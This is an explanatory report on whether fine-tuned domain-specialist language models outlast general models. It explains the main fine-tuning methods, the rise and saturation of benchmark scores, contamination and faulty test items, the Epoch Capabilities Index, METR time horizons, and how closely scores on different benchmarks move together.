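# Benchmark trends in large language models and the case for fine-tuned domain specialists

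## What is a domain specialist, and what does it compete with?

A domain specialist is a language model whose developers have trained it further on one field or task, such as law, medicine or software engineering. It competes with general-purpose models, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train on broad data and sell for any task. An organisation with a lot of work in one field can train a specialist now, or it can use today's general model and switch to a better one next year. The second option takes little effort, so a specialist has to stay ahead of general models by enough, and for long enough, to repay the cost of making it. That cost depends on what one counts. In August 2026, Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, launched a model for legal, tax and news work. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues) puts the computing cost of the model's final training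 run at under $450,000 and the cost of the whole development effort at about $40 million.

### How a language model learns, and how people score it

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2025) writes it as y = M(x; θ), where x is the input text, θ is the weights and y is the output text. Almost every way of adapting a model to a field changes either θ or x, and domain specialists come from changing θ.

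Pretraining sets the weights in the first place. Software splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model has to predict each token from the ones before it. In an example from *Context Matters* (2026), an introductory post from Northeastern University, a model given "this invoice is" should assign a higher probability to "challenging" than to "tasty". The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so the penalty is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p falls. After each batch of text, the training algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Facts help to predict text, so the weights come to hold a good deal of knowledge as well as grammar.

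A freshly pretrained model can only continue a text. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples or graded tasks, turns it into a model that answers questions and follows instructions. General-purpose models also go through plenty of fine-tuning, but a domain specialist's extra training concentrates on one field.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, publishes one called the Legal Agent Benchmark, with more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas. Each task has a short request like one a partner might send to a junior lawyer, a folder of client documents, and an expert's checklist of what the finished work must contain. A second language model marks each checklist item as passed or failed.

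The scoring rule can matter as much as the tasks. Chen and colleagues report a score of 83.7% on this benchmark for Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which appears to be the share of checklist points met. Harvey instead counts only the tasks on which a model meets every point. It reports that further training almost doubled Kimi K3's score by this measure, a gain of nine percentage points, which implies that the original model fully passed only about one task in ten.

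### Ways of specialising the weights

Continued pretraining means training a model further on next-token prediction, using raw text from one field, mainly to add knowledge. PMC-LLaMA is an early medical example. According to Song and colleagues, its developers trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 4.9 million biomedical articles, going through them five times.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs, each made up of an input and the answer the model should give. The penalty is calculated as in pretraining, but only on the answer. Google made Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning its general model, PaLM 2, in this way on a mixture of medical question-and-answer sets.

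Reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts but no model answer. OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes sampling several responses to each prompt, scoring them with a grader, and adjusting the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Harvey trained its legal model Tenet on about 1,750 tasks like those in its benchmark, in groups of eight attempts at the same task. The reward combined the share of checklist points met with the number of legal issues solved, plus a bonus for a perfect attempt. If a model never succeeds at a task, there is nothing to reinforce. OpenAI also warns against tasks on which qualified experts, working independently, disagree.

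Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the number of values learned in training. A 4,096 × 4,096 block of weights W contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes W and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices, where B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096. At a rank of r = 64, only 524,288 numbers are trained, about 3% as many. FinGPT is a family of financial models made by adapting open models with LoRA on roughly 50,000 examples. LoRA determines which numbers change but not the training signal, so developers can combine it with any of the other methods. Tenet, for example, is a rank-64 LoRA trained by reinforcement learning. Thomson's developers, by contrast, updated all the weights.

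In distillation, a large teacher model labels inputs from the field and a smaller student model trains on those labels. According to *Context Matters*, the usual aim is a faster and cheaper model rather than a better one. The teacher need not be larger, though. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) describes a specialist trained from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using only questions and answers in a field such as chemistry. Transferring the specialist's reasoning to a second copy of Qwen3-8B improved that copy's performance on the field's tasks. Chen and colleagues avoided large-scale distillation for Thomson, arguing that it requires a stronger teacher, which the student can seldom surpass.

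Real projects combine these methods. The software company Cursor built its coding model, Composer 2, by continuing pretraining on mostly code and then applying reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) presents this as a general process for building specialists. The company ran the reinforcement learning with the same tools the model has in the finished product, so that training would resemble actual use. All such training carries some risk of eroding abilities outside the field.

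All of these methods require access to the weights, and that access is narrowing for closed models. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune some of its models on its own servers, but according to its *Deprecations*, it closed this service to new organisations on May 7, 2026, and active customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. OpenAI gives no reason there, so the closure is weak evidence about whether fine-tuning works. A model fine-tuned on the service runs only until OpenAI retires its base model. Thomson, Tenet and Composer 2 all start from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and keep.

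### Rivals that leave the weights alone

The cheapest alternative to a domain specialist is a general model with a better prompt, meaning better instructions and examples alongside the question. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* tested leading general models on six small judgments that the hedge fund's analysts make daily, such as whether a news article matters to an investor. The models averaged about 50% accuracy when given a bare statement of each task. Instructions written by Bridgewater's experts, together with a reframing of some tasks, raised accuracy to the mid-70s. Automatic prompt optimisation did not raise it further.

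Retrieval looks up relevant documents and places them in the input alongside the question. In the invoice example from *Context Matters*, a system assigning a new invoice to an account could first fetch the most similar past invoices and show the model how clerks coded them. Retrieval suits information that changes often, since updating a document store is much easier than retraining a model. It fails when the search returns the wrong documents.

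The third competitor is software that lets a model run searches, query databases and execute code, reading each result before its next step. A model working in such a loop is usually called an agent. ChemCrow gives a general model tools that chemists designed for tasks such as planning a synthesis, and GeneGPT answers questions about genes by querying the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information.

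A prompt, a document store and a set of tools mostly carry over when a stronger general model comes out, whereas tuned weights are tied to the model they came from. But prompting, retrieval and tools can fall short. In *What I learned from companies training their own models*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of C3 AI, a software company with a programming framework that does not appear in public data. On the company's internal coding test, retrieval alone produced an 11% pass rate. Agents and tools raised leading general models to around 60%, but each response took about two minutes. C3 AI then trained its own model, which can also use retrieval and tools.

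### Specialist models and specialist products

A specialist product is a tool for one field that adds retrieval, prompts or an interface to a language model, which may or may not have specialised weights. Thomson is a specialist model, while CoCounsel, the legal assistant that Thomson Reuters sells, is a specialist product. Lorica, who interviewed the company's chief technology officer, reports that Thomson handles only about 5 to 10% of the model work inside CoCounsel, and that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, along with some smaller ones, handle the rest. Lorica and SiliconANGLE's *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (2026) both report that Thomson mainly reviews documents in bulk. A study of CoCounsel as a whole would therefore mostly test general-purpose models.

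Outsiders often cannot tell which weights they are testing. The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base* reports that the launch announcement did not name the model underneath Thomson; the chief technology officer told a reporter that it was Alibaba's Qwen. Willison (2026) reproduces a post in which the Chinese developer of Kimi K2.5 confirmed, after outside reports had suggested it, that Composer 2 was built on its model. The closed general models are no more transparent. Chen and colleagues could reach them only through their owners' servers, and could not rule out hidden instructions or other scaffolding there.

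The software around a model can change its benchmark score by as much as training does. Harvey ran the unmodified Kimi K3 on a benchmark of corporate legal work, using its own software to supply the files and tools, and it scored 67.5%. The benchmark's publisher had measured 58.8% for the same model with different software.

The same problem affects the most striking figure for Thomson. In *How we built Thomson*, Kardos-Nyheim (2026) reports that on long legal research tasks 83% of its claims held up against the sources it cited, compared with 65% and 68% for two leading general models. But Thomson was searching Westlaw and another of the company's curated legal databases, while the general models searched the open web. When Chen and colleagues gave every model the same tools, Thomson scored 88.9% on legal research and the general-purpose Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.8%. The two tests measure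 slightly different things, but much of the first gap probably came from the databases. To isolate what specialised weights contribute, one has to compare a specialist with the model it started from, using identical tools and prompts.

### The two positions

One position holds that general training overtakes specialists, and Harvey's record illustrates this. In *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024), Harvey announced that its proprietary models were well ahead of publicly available ones on legal tasks. Harvey (2025) reported that, by May 2025, seven general models running inside its software had passed the system it first tested. In *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026), the company put the rise in general models' scores, without its software, at 60% to 90%.

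*ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for teaching-related tasks, similarly found that general models had matched or passed two education specialists within months through ordinary updates. The paper suggests this happened because most teaching material is public, so a stronger general model may already have absorbed what the specialist's training was meant to add. Comparisons at a single date are weaker evidence. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), four science specialists averaged 25.0% and 24 general models averaged 37.3%, but the specialists may have started from weaker models.

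In *Why I Believe in SOTA Models Over Custom Ones* (SOTA means "state of the art"), Miessler (2026) argues that tasks that look narrow, such as labelling emails or processing security alerts, draw on broad competence, just as an experienced person does them better than a novice. He expects general models to become cheap enough for such work, with the right context supplied in the prompt.

The other position holds that domain data gives a lasting advantage. Its best argument is that some knowledge will never appear in a general model's training data and can't be fully written down. Bridgewater trained an open model on its investors' judgments and reached 84.7% accuracy, against 78.2% for the best general model with the best prompts. It also found that newer general models improved only slowly on these tasks. Because Bridgewater set the tasks, supplied the labels and trained the fine-tuned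 model, the result shows a gain by the firm's own standards, not a neutral evaluator's, though the firm's standards are the relevant ones for a private judgment task.

Kardos-Nyheim makes the case for a specialist model that serves a whole profession. He argues that general capability will become abundant, and that the scarce inputs are proprietary archives and experts who know what a correct answer looks like. He also rejects the idea that a specialist can't improve as general models advance, because his team has changed the model underneath Thomson many times and expects to keep doing so. On this view, the data and the tests are the lasting assets, and the weights are replaceable. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, so the argument holds only if the gain from domain training exceeds that lag each time the underlying model changes. Thomson Reuters has a commercial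 interest in this argument because it earns its money from its proprietary archive.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because their evidence mostly concerns different kinds of specialists. Evidence that general models overtake specialists comes mostly from specialists in whole fields, where much of the knowledge is public, and from systems frozen at one date. Evidence that specialists keep their advantage comes mostly from single firms with private data. CMS's *Small but mighty* (2026), a law firm's commentary on a Financial Times article, makes the same distinction, arguing that specialists for entire professions are often overtaken quickly, while tuning for an individual firm may last. It is still unclear how much private judgment a general model could pick up from a long enough prompt, and how often a firm can afford to retrain.

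Some companies use both general and specialist models. *Rent the frontier model, own the one trained on your work* (Neely, 2026) relays investor Matt Turck's argument that firms should pay for the strongest general models when they need broad ability, and own smaller open models trained on records of their own work. Neely cautions that few people outside a handful of laboratories know how to do that training well. Harvey has moved in this direction. In February 2026 it reported that general models had reached 90% on its original benchmark, and it later released Tenet, the first model it had trained from open weights.

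## How have benchmark scores changed across model generations?

General models' scores have risen with almost every generation, and the argument against specialists relies on that rise. Its shape depends heavily on how researchers measure it. On a single benchmark, scores usually stay near zero for a while, climb steeply over a few releases and flatten out near the top, and researchers then switch to a harder test. To track progress over a longer period, they have to combine many benchmarks or measure something other than the percentage of tasks solved.

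### From launch to saturation

FrontierMath is a collection of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch AI introduced the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 still scored under 10% in early 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, reached about 75%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in June. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem in the tier that no earlier model had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning the best models score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them.

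Epoch AI revised FrontierMath between the two results, so the 5% and the 97.6% are scores on different sets of problems. As Tech Jacks Solutions notes, a higher score on the new version may reflect a better model, the removal of flawed problems, or both. The removal probably explains little of the rise. If a model had solved 10% of the old set and Epoch AI had then discarded half the problems, all of which the model had failed, its score would have risen only to 20%.

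Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose about as fast. This benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation requires a model to explore unfamiliar games without instructions and work out the rules and the goal. At launch, every leading model scored under 1%, with the highest score, 0.50%, going to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next. Whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated therefore depends on whether the adapter counts as part of the model.

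Any one benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty, so it can hide differences between models that are all too weak or too strong for it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much stronger. OpenAI's far later o1 and o3 would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an older test of commonsense reasoning. A test that is too hard or too easy for both a specialist and a general model can hide the difference between them in the same way. General models had reached 90% on Harvey's first legal benchmark by February 2026, so no specialist could beat them there by more than ten points.

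### Contamination and faulty test items

Researchers also retire benchmarks when they stop trusting the scores. SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of coding ability. Each task is a real bug report from an open-source project; the model edits the code, and automated tests check whether the fix works. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) gives OpenAI's two reasons: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

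Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. It happens easily because developers gather much of that data from the public web, which includes open-source bugs and their fixes. A model that has memorised a fix can reproduce it without being able to repair a similar bug it has never seen. Contamination raises some models' scores more than others' because developers train on different data.

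Faulty tests lower scores. For example, a test might require a specific function name that the bug report never mentions. OpenAI found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited, which were only a subset of the benchmark.

Flawed tests and contaminated training data together make scores near the top of the scale hard to interpret. Suppose the tests for 10% of the problems accept only the exact fix that the original programmers wrote. A strong model that has never seen those fixes will level off at around 90%, so a model that scores 95% has probably memorised some of them. Above about 90%, a higher score is better evidence of contamination than of ability.

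Other benchmarks have similar problems. Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 38% reuse existing benchmarks or exams, which increases the risk that models have memorised the answers. Researchers also disagree about how much contamination there is in medical exam questions. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes a statistical way to find faulty questions. It flags those whose pattern of right and wrong answers across models doesn't fit the rest of the test, such as a question that strong models miss and weak ones get right. A language model then screens the flagged questions, and human experts make the final decision. Across nine widely used benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions the method ranked as most suspicious had flaws. A Stanford University news article on the work (2025) adds that such errors can cause a weak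 model to rank above a better one, and that developers use these scores to decide where to put money and research effort.

Even with sound questions, test settings can change a model's score by several points. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch AI found that one model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. The effect is larger for agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified.

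No single test has replaced SWE-bench Verified. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, includes Terminal-Bench v4.0, SWE-Atlas-QnA and DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Terminal-Bench v4.0 (56% against 37%) and SWE-Atlas-QnA (62% against 54%), but lower on DeepSWE (68% against 72%). The software company Cognition has since launched *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), which grades a code change on whether the project's maintainer would accept it. The best FrontierCode score in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) was 49.1%. Models still have room to improve on all of these tests, as they once did on SWE-bench Verified.

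### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Because tests come and go, a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may have hardly any in common. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, get around this with a formula that gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty on the same scale:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. A benchmark whose tasks are about equally hard has a large α, because a model that can solve one can solve most of them. If the tasks range from easy to very hard, α is small and the score rises gradually.

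Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs, but the fit can still compare models that share no benchmark. If one benchmark has scores for models X and Y, and another has scores for Y and Z, the fit can place X and Z on the same scale. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a mild penalty on extreme values.

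The scores alone do not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every C and D would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling every C and D and halving every α. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. One step on this scale is a capability unit.

On this scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 2.65. For WinoGrande, the formula predicts σ(1.60) = 83% for GPT-4 and σ(2.65) = 93% for GPT-5. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 would score σ(2 × (1.60 − 2)) = σ(−0.8) = 31%, and GPT-5 would score σ(2 × (2.65 − 2)) = σ(1.3) = 79%. On a much harder hypothetical benchmark, with a difficulty of 5, both models would score close to zero.

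| Benchmark | Difficulty D | Slope α | GPT-4 (C = 1.60) | GPT-5 (C = 2.65) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0 | 1 | 83% | 93% | 10 |
| Invented, medium | 2 | 2 | 31% | 79% | 48 |
| Invented, hard | 5 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.8 |

The gain in capability is 1.05 units in every row, but a reader might conclude that progress had nearly stopped if they saw only WinoGrande, or that a breakthrough had occurred if they saw only the medium benchmark. A specialist's margin over a general model calls for similar caution, because a given difference in ability can produce a score gap of one point or fifty.

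The formula fits the data reasonably well, accounting on average for 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. But it fits some benchmarks badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code. A single capability number per model can't represent such differences. Ho and colleagues also think the fit overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models have scored well on them.

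The formula does not use release dates, but when Ho and colleagues plotted the estimates against them, the models that set a new record at release lay close to a straight line. The line rose 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). One year's rise is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index since GPT-4

Epoch AI maintains and updates a version of this scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one capability unit equals roughly 24 ECI points. A score has no meaning by itself, and the scale has no maximum. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards and from developers, who may report selectively.

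These are some of the models that Epoch AI lists as the strongest at release, in data from September 1, 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
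| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 overlap almost completely, so their order is uncertain. Scores also shift a little as Epoch AI adds data and refits the index. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 154.0 in an earlier analysis. No model from July or August 2026 beat Claude Fable 5, but newer models have since passed it. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index, according to the Epoch AI report *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

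Scores began rising faster with reasoning models, which developers train, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI's straight-line fits rise by 6 points a year for the ten record-setting non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and by 14 points a year for the thirteen record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5.

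The date of the change is less certain than its direction. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration of the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, but these are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning therefore works well. A firm considering a legal or medical specialist model cannot assume that progress in its field sped up as much.

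### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it uses expert estimates instead. It then runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

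A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so the odds on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours when METR first measured it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

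METR published its first results in March 2025, using 170 tasks. The best model then had a time horizon of about an hour, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). This brought the total to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people completing only five of those 31, and the other times were estimates. It also moved to different testing software, which it found made little difference. The new tasks lowered the results for old models and raised them for newer ones.

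| Model | Time horizon on the 170 tasks | Time horizon on the 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

Most of the new figures fall within the margins of error of the old ones, but together they shorten the doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so part of the apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks.

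The set of 228 tasks also soon neared saturation. In March 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and described the task set as nearly saturated. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR found that other reasonable curves would cut recent models' time horizons by up to 35%, and that the choice of tasks often introduces an uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction.

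In November 2026 METR published results on a third task set, which included much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months and time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new tasks with checkable answers. Models did less well on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR, but its staff found none of them useful. It also reports that models fell short of human performance when scoring philosophical arguments.

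The ECI and the time horizon show fairly similar rates of progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, that gives 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, which matches METR's figure of 131 days. Ho and colleagues also found that a model's capability closely predicts its time horizon. Both measures weight programming and mathematics heavily, which makes this agreement less impressive.

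Even when benchmarks agree with one another, their scores may not predict how well models do ordinary work. METR describes its own tasks as much cleaner than real jobs, since they are self-contained and software can grade them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons that forecasters had derived from the ECI with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks that models complete inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is expected because companies choose and grade their tasks differently from METR, but Naam also found that the gap was widening, which would mean that real-world ability is growing more slowly than the benchmarks imply. Hong tested six models, including the two that lead the ECI, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the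 standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### What "steady" means

Scores on a single benchmark do not rise steadily. Steady improvement in general models has to mean either that the best ECI rises by a similar number of points each year or that the time horizon doubles at regular intervals. The best ECI has risen fairly steadily since late 2024. Between August 2025 and June 2026 it went from 150.0 to 162.5, or about 15 points a year, close to the trend of 14.

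A single company's progress can be much less regular. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report on Anthropic, which found that capabilities have advanced at roughly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. In Epoch AI's table, gains by Anthropic's best model also sped up, from about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to about 22 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind GPT-5, whereas Claude Fable 5 set the record, so at least part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up. A buyer who can switch suppliers benefits from the pace of the overall record, which changed much less.

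A deeper objection is that capability has no natural unit. A rise from 130 to 140 on the ECI may not represent the same gain in ability as a rise from 150 to 160. Benchmark scores rank models, but many scales with different spacing would produce the same ranking.

Ho and colleagues' formula shows that the same benchmark scores can fit different capability scales. If each capability C is replaced with A = e^C and each difficulty D with B = e^D, the formula becomes score = A^α / (A^α + B^α) and predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. On the original scale, GPT-4 has 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models gain a constant 0.55 units a year. On the new scale, GPT-4 has 5.0 and GPT-5 has 14.2, and the best models improve by 73% a year, so each year's gain is larger than the last. No benchmark result could show which scale is right. Epoch AI describes its scale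 as linear in the sense that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, which is a reasonable convention that follows from the shape of curve it assumes for the benchmarks.

This objection could apply to the comparison between 6 and 14 points a year, because the two rates come from almost separate parts of the scale. The record-setting non-reasoning models range from 126 to 138 on the ECI, and the reasoning models range from 137 to 162. If points are easier to gain higher up the scale, progress sped up less than the two rates suggest.

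Time horizons are measured in natural units such as hours, but equal ratios of human time need not be equal steps in difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming a linear relation between difficulty for models and the logarithm of human time. He found that the relation is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for a model than a 2-minute one. Increasing a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

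The best models passed through that easy stretch in 2024. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a time horizon of about 5 minutes on METR's 228 tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had one of about an hour. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in METR's measure to October 2024, and the easy stretch may account for some of it. It can't account for the later growth, because Fithian's relation is close to a straight line in that range. The time horizon rose from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is nearly five doublings in 20 months, or about one every four months. Even allowing for the changes in METR's tasks, that is much faster than the original doubling time of seven months.

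Rankings stay the same under any change of scale. If GPT-5 is above GPT-4 on one scale, it is above it on every scale that fits the same scores. Comparing general models with specialists requires little more than rankings, because whether next year's general model will beat a given specialist on a given task depends on their order, and the date on which it does so is the same on any scale. A specialist's lead can therefore be measured in months even if capability points are arbitrary. However, "the specialist is worth ten ECI points" has no fixed meaning, and neither does the claim that general models improved twice as much this year as last.

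Model rankings also depend on the test. The ECI ranks models by broad ability, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. A specialist's rank on the index is therefore a poor guide to whether it is worth using, and models have to be compared on tasks from that field instead.

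## Do gains in general models reach every field equally?

The case for a fine-tuned specialist depends heavily on whether general models improve in its field without anyone working on that field. If all of a model's abilities rise together, specialists in contract law and programming lose their leads at about the same pace. If developers have to pay for progress in each field separately, a specialist keeps its lead until a developer decides its field is worth the money. Benchmark scores do not easily distinguish the two cases, because in both, each new model does better on nearly every test.

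### How closely scores move together

Epoch AI measured the agreement between benchmarks with the Spearman rank correlation, which ignores the scores themselves and compares the order in which two benchmarks place the same models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, near 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n models the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's positions in the two orders. Suppose five models finish 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on a maths test and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a coding test. Four models have moved by one place, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

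Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between models' scores for every pair among 15 benchmarks (elsewhere it says 17) and found a median of 0.73. When it sorted the benchmarks by hand into maths, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. So a model's rank on a maths test predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on a second maths test.

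Part of this agreement comes from differences in release date. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart rank the same way on almost any test, which raises the correlation between benchmarks that cover a long period. METR's time horizons, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Suppose two benchmarks each rank ten models, two from each of five years. Newer models always beat older ones, and a separate coin toss on each benchmark decides the order of the two models from the same year. The expected rank correlation between the benchmarks is 0.97, even though they have only release year in common.

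The shared rise in scores over time gives the owner of a specialist model reason to worry, because it means that later general models have been better at everything anyone measured. But it does not show why they were better, and the owner needs to know why to judge whether the pattern will hold in a field that few people measure.

### One large component

Principal component analysis is another way to look at the same data. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham applied it to the data behind the ECI, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component held about half the variance. Its weights were all positive,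 and the largest ranged only from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so it is not far from a plain average. Compared with the components of random data of the same shape, the first was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. Burnham filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which probably makes the benchmarks look a little more alike than they are.

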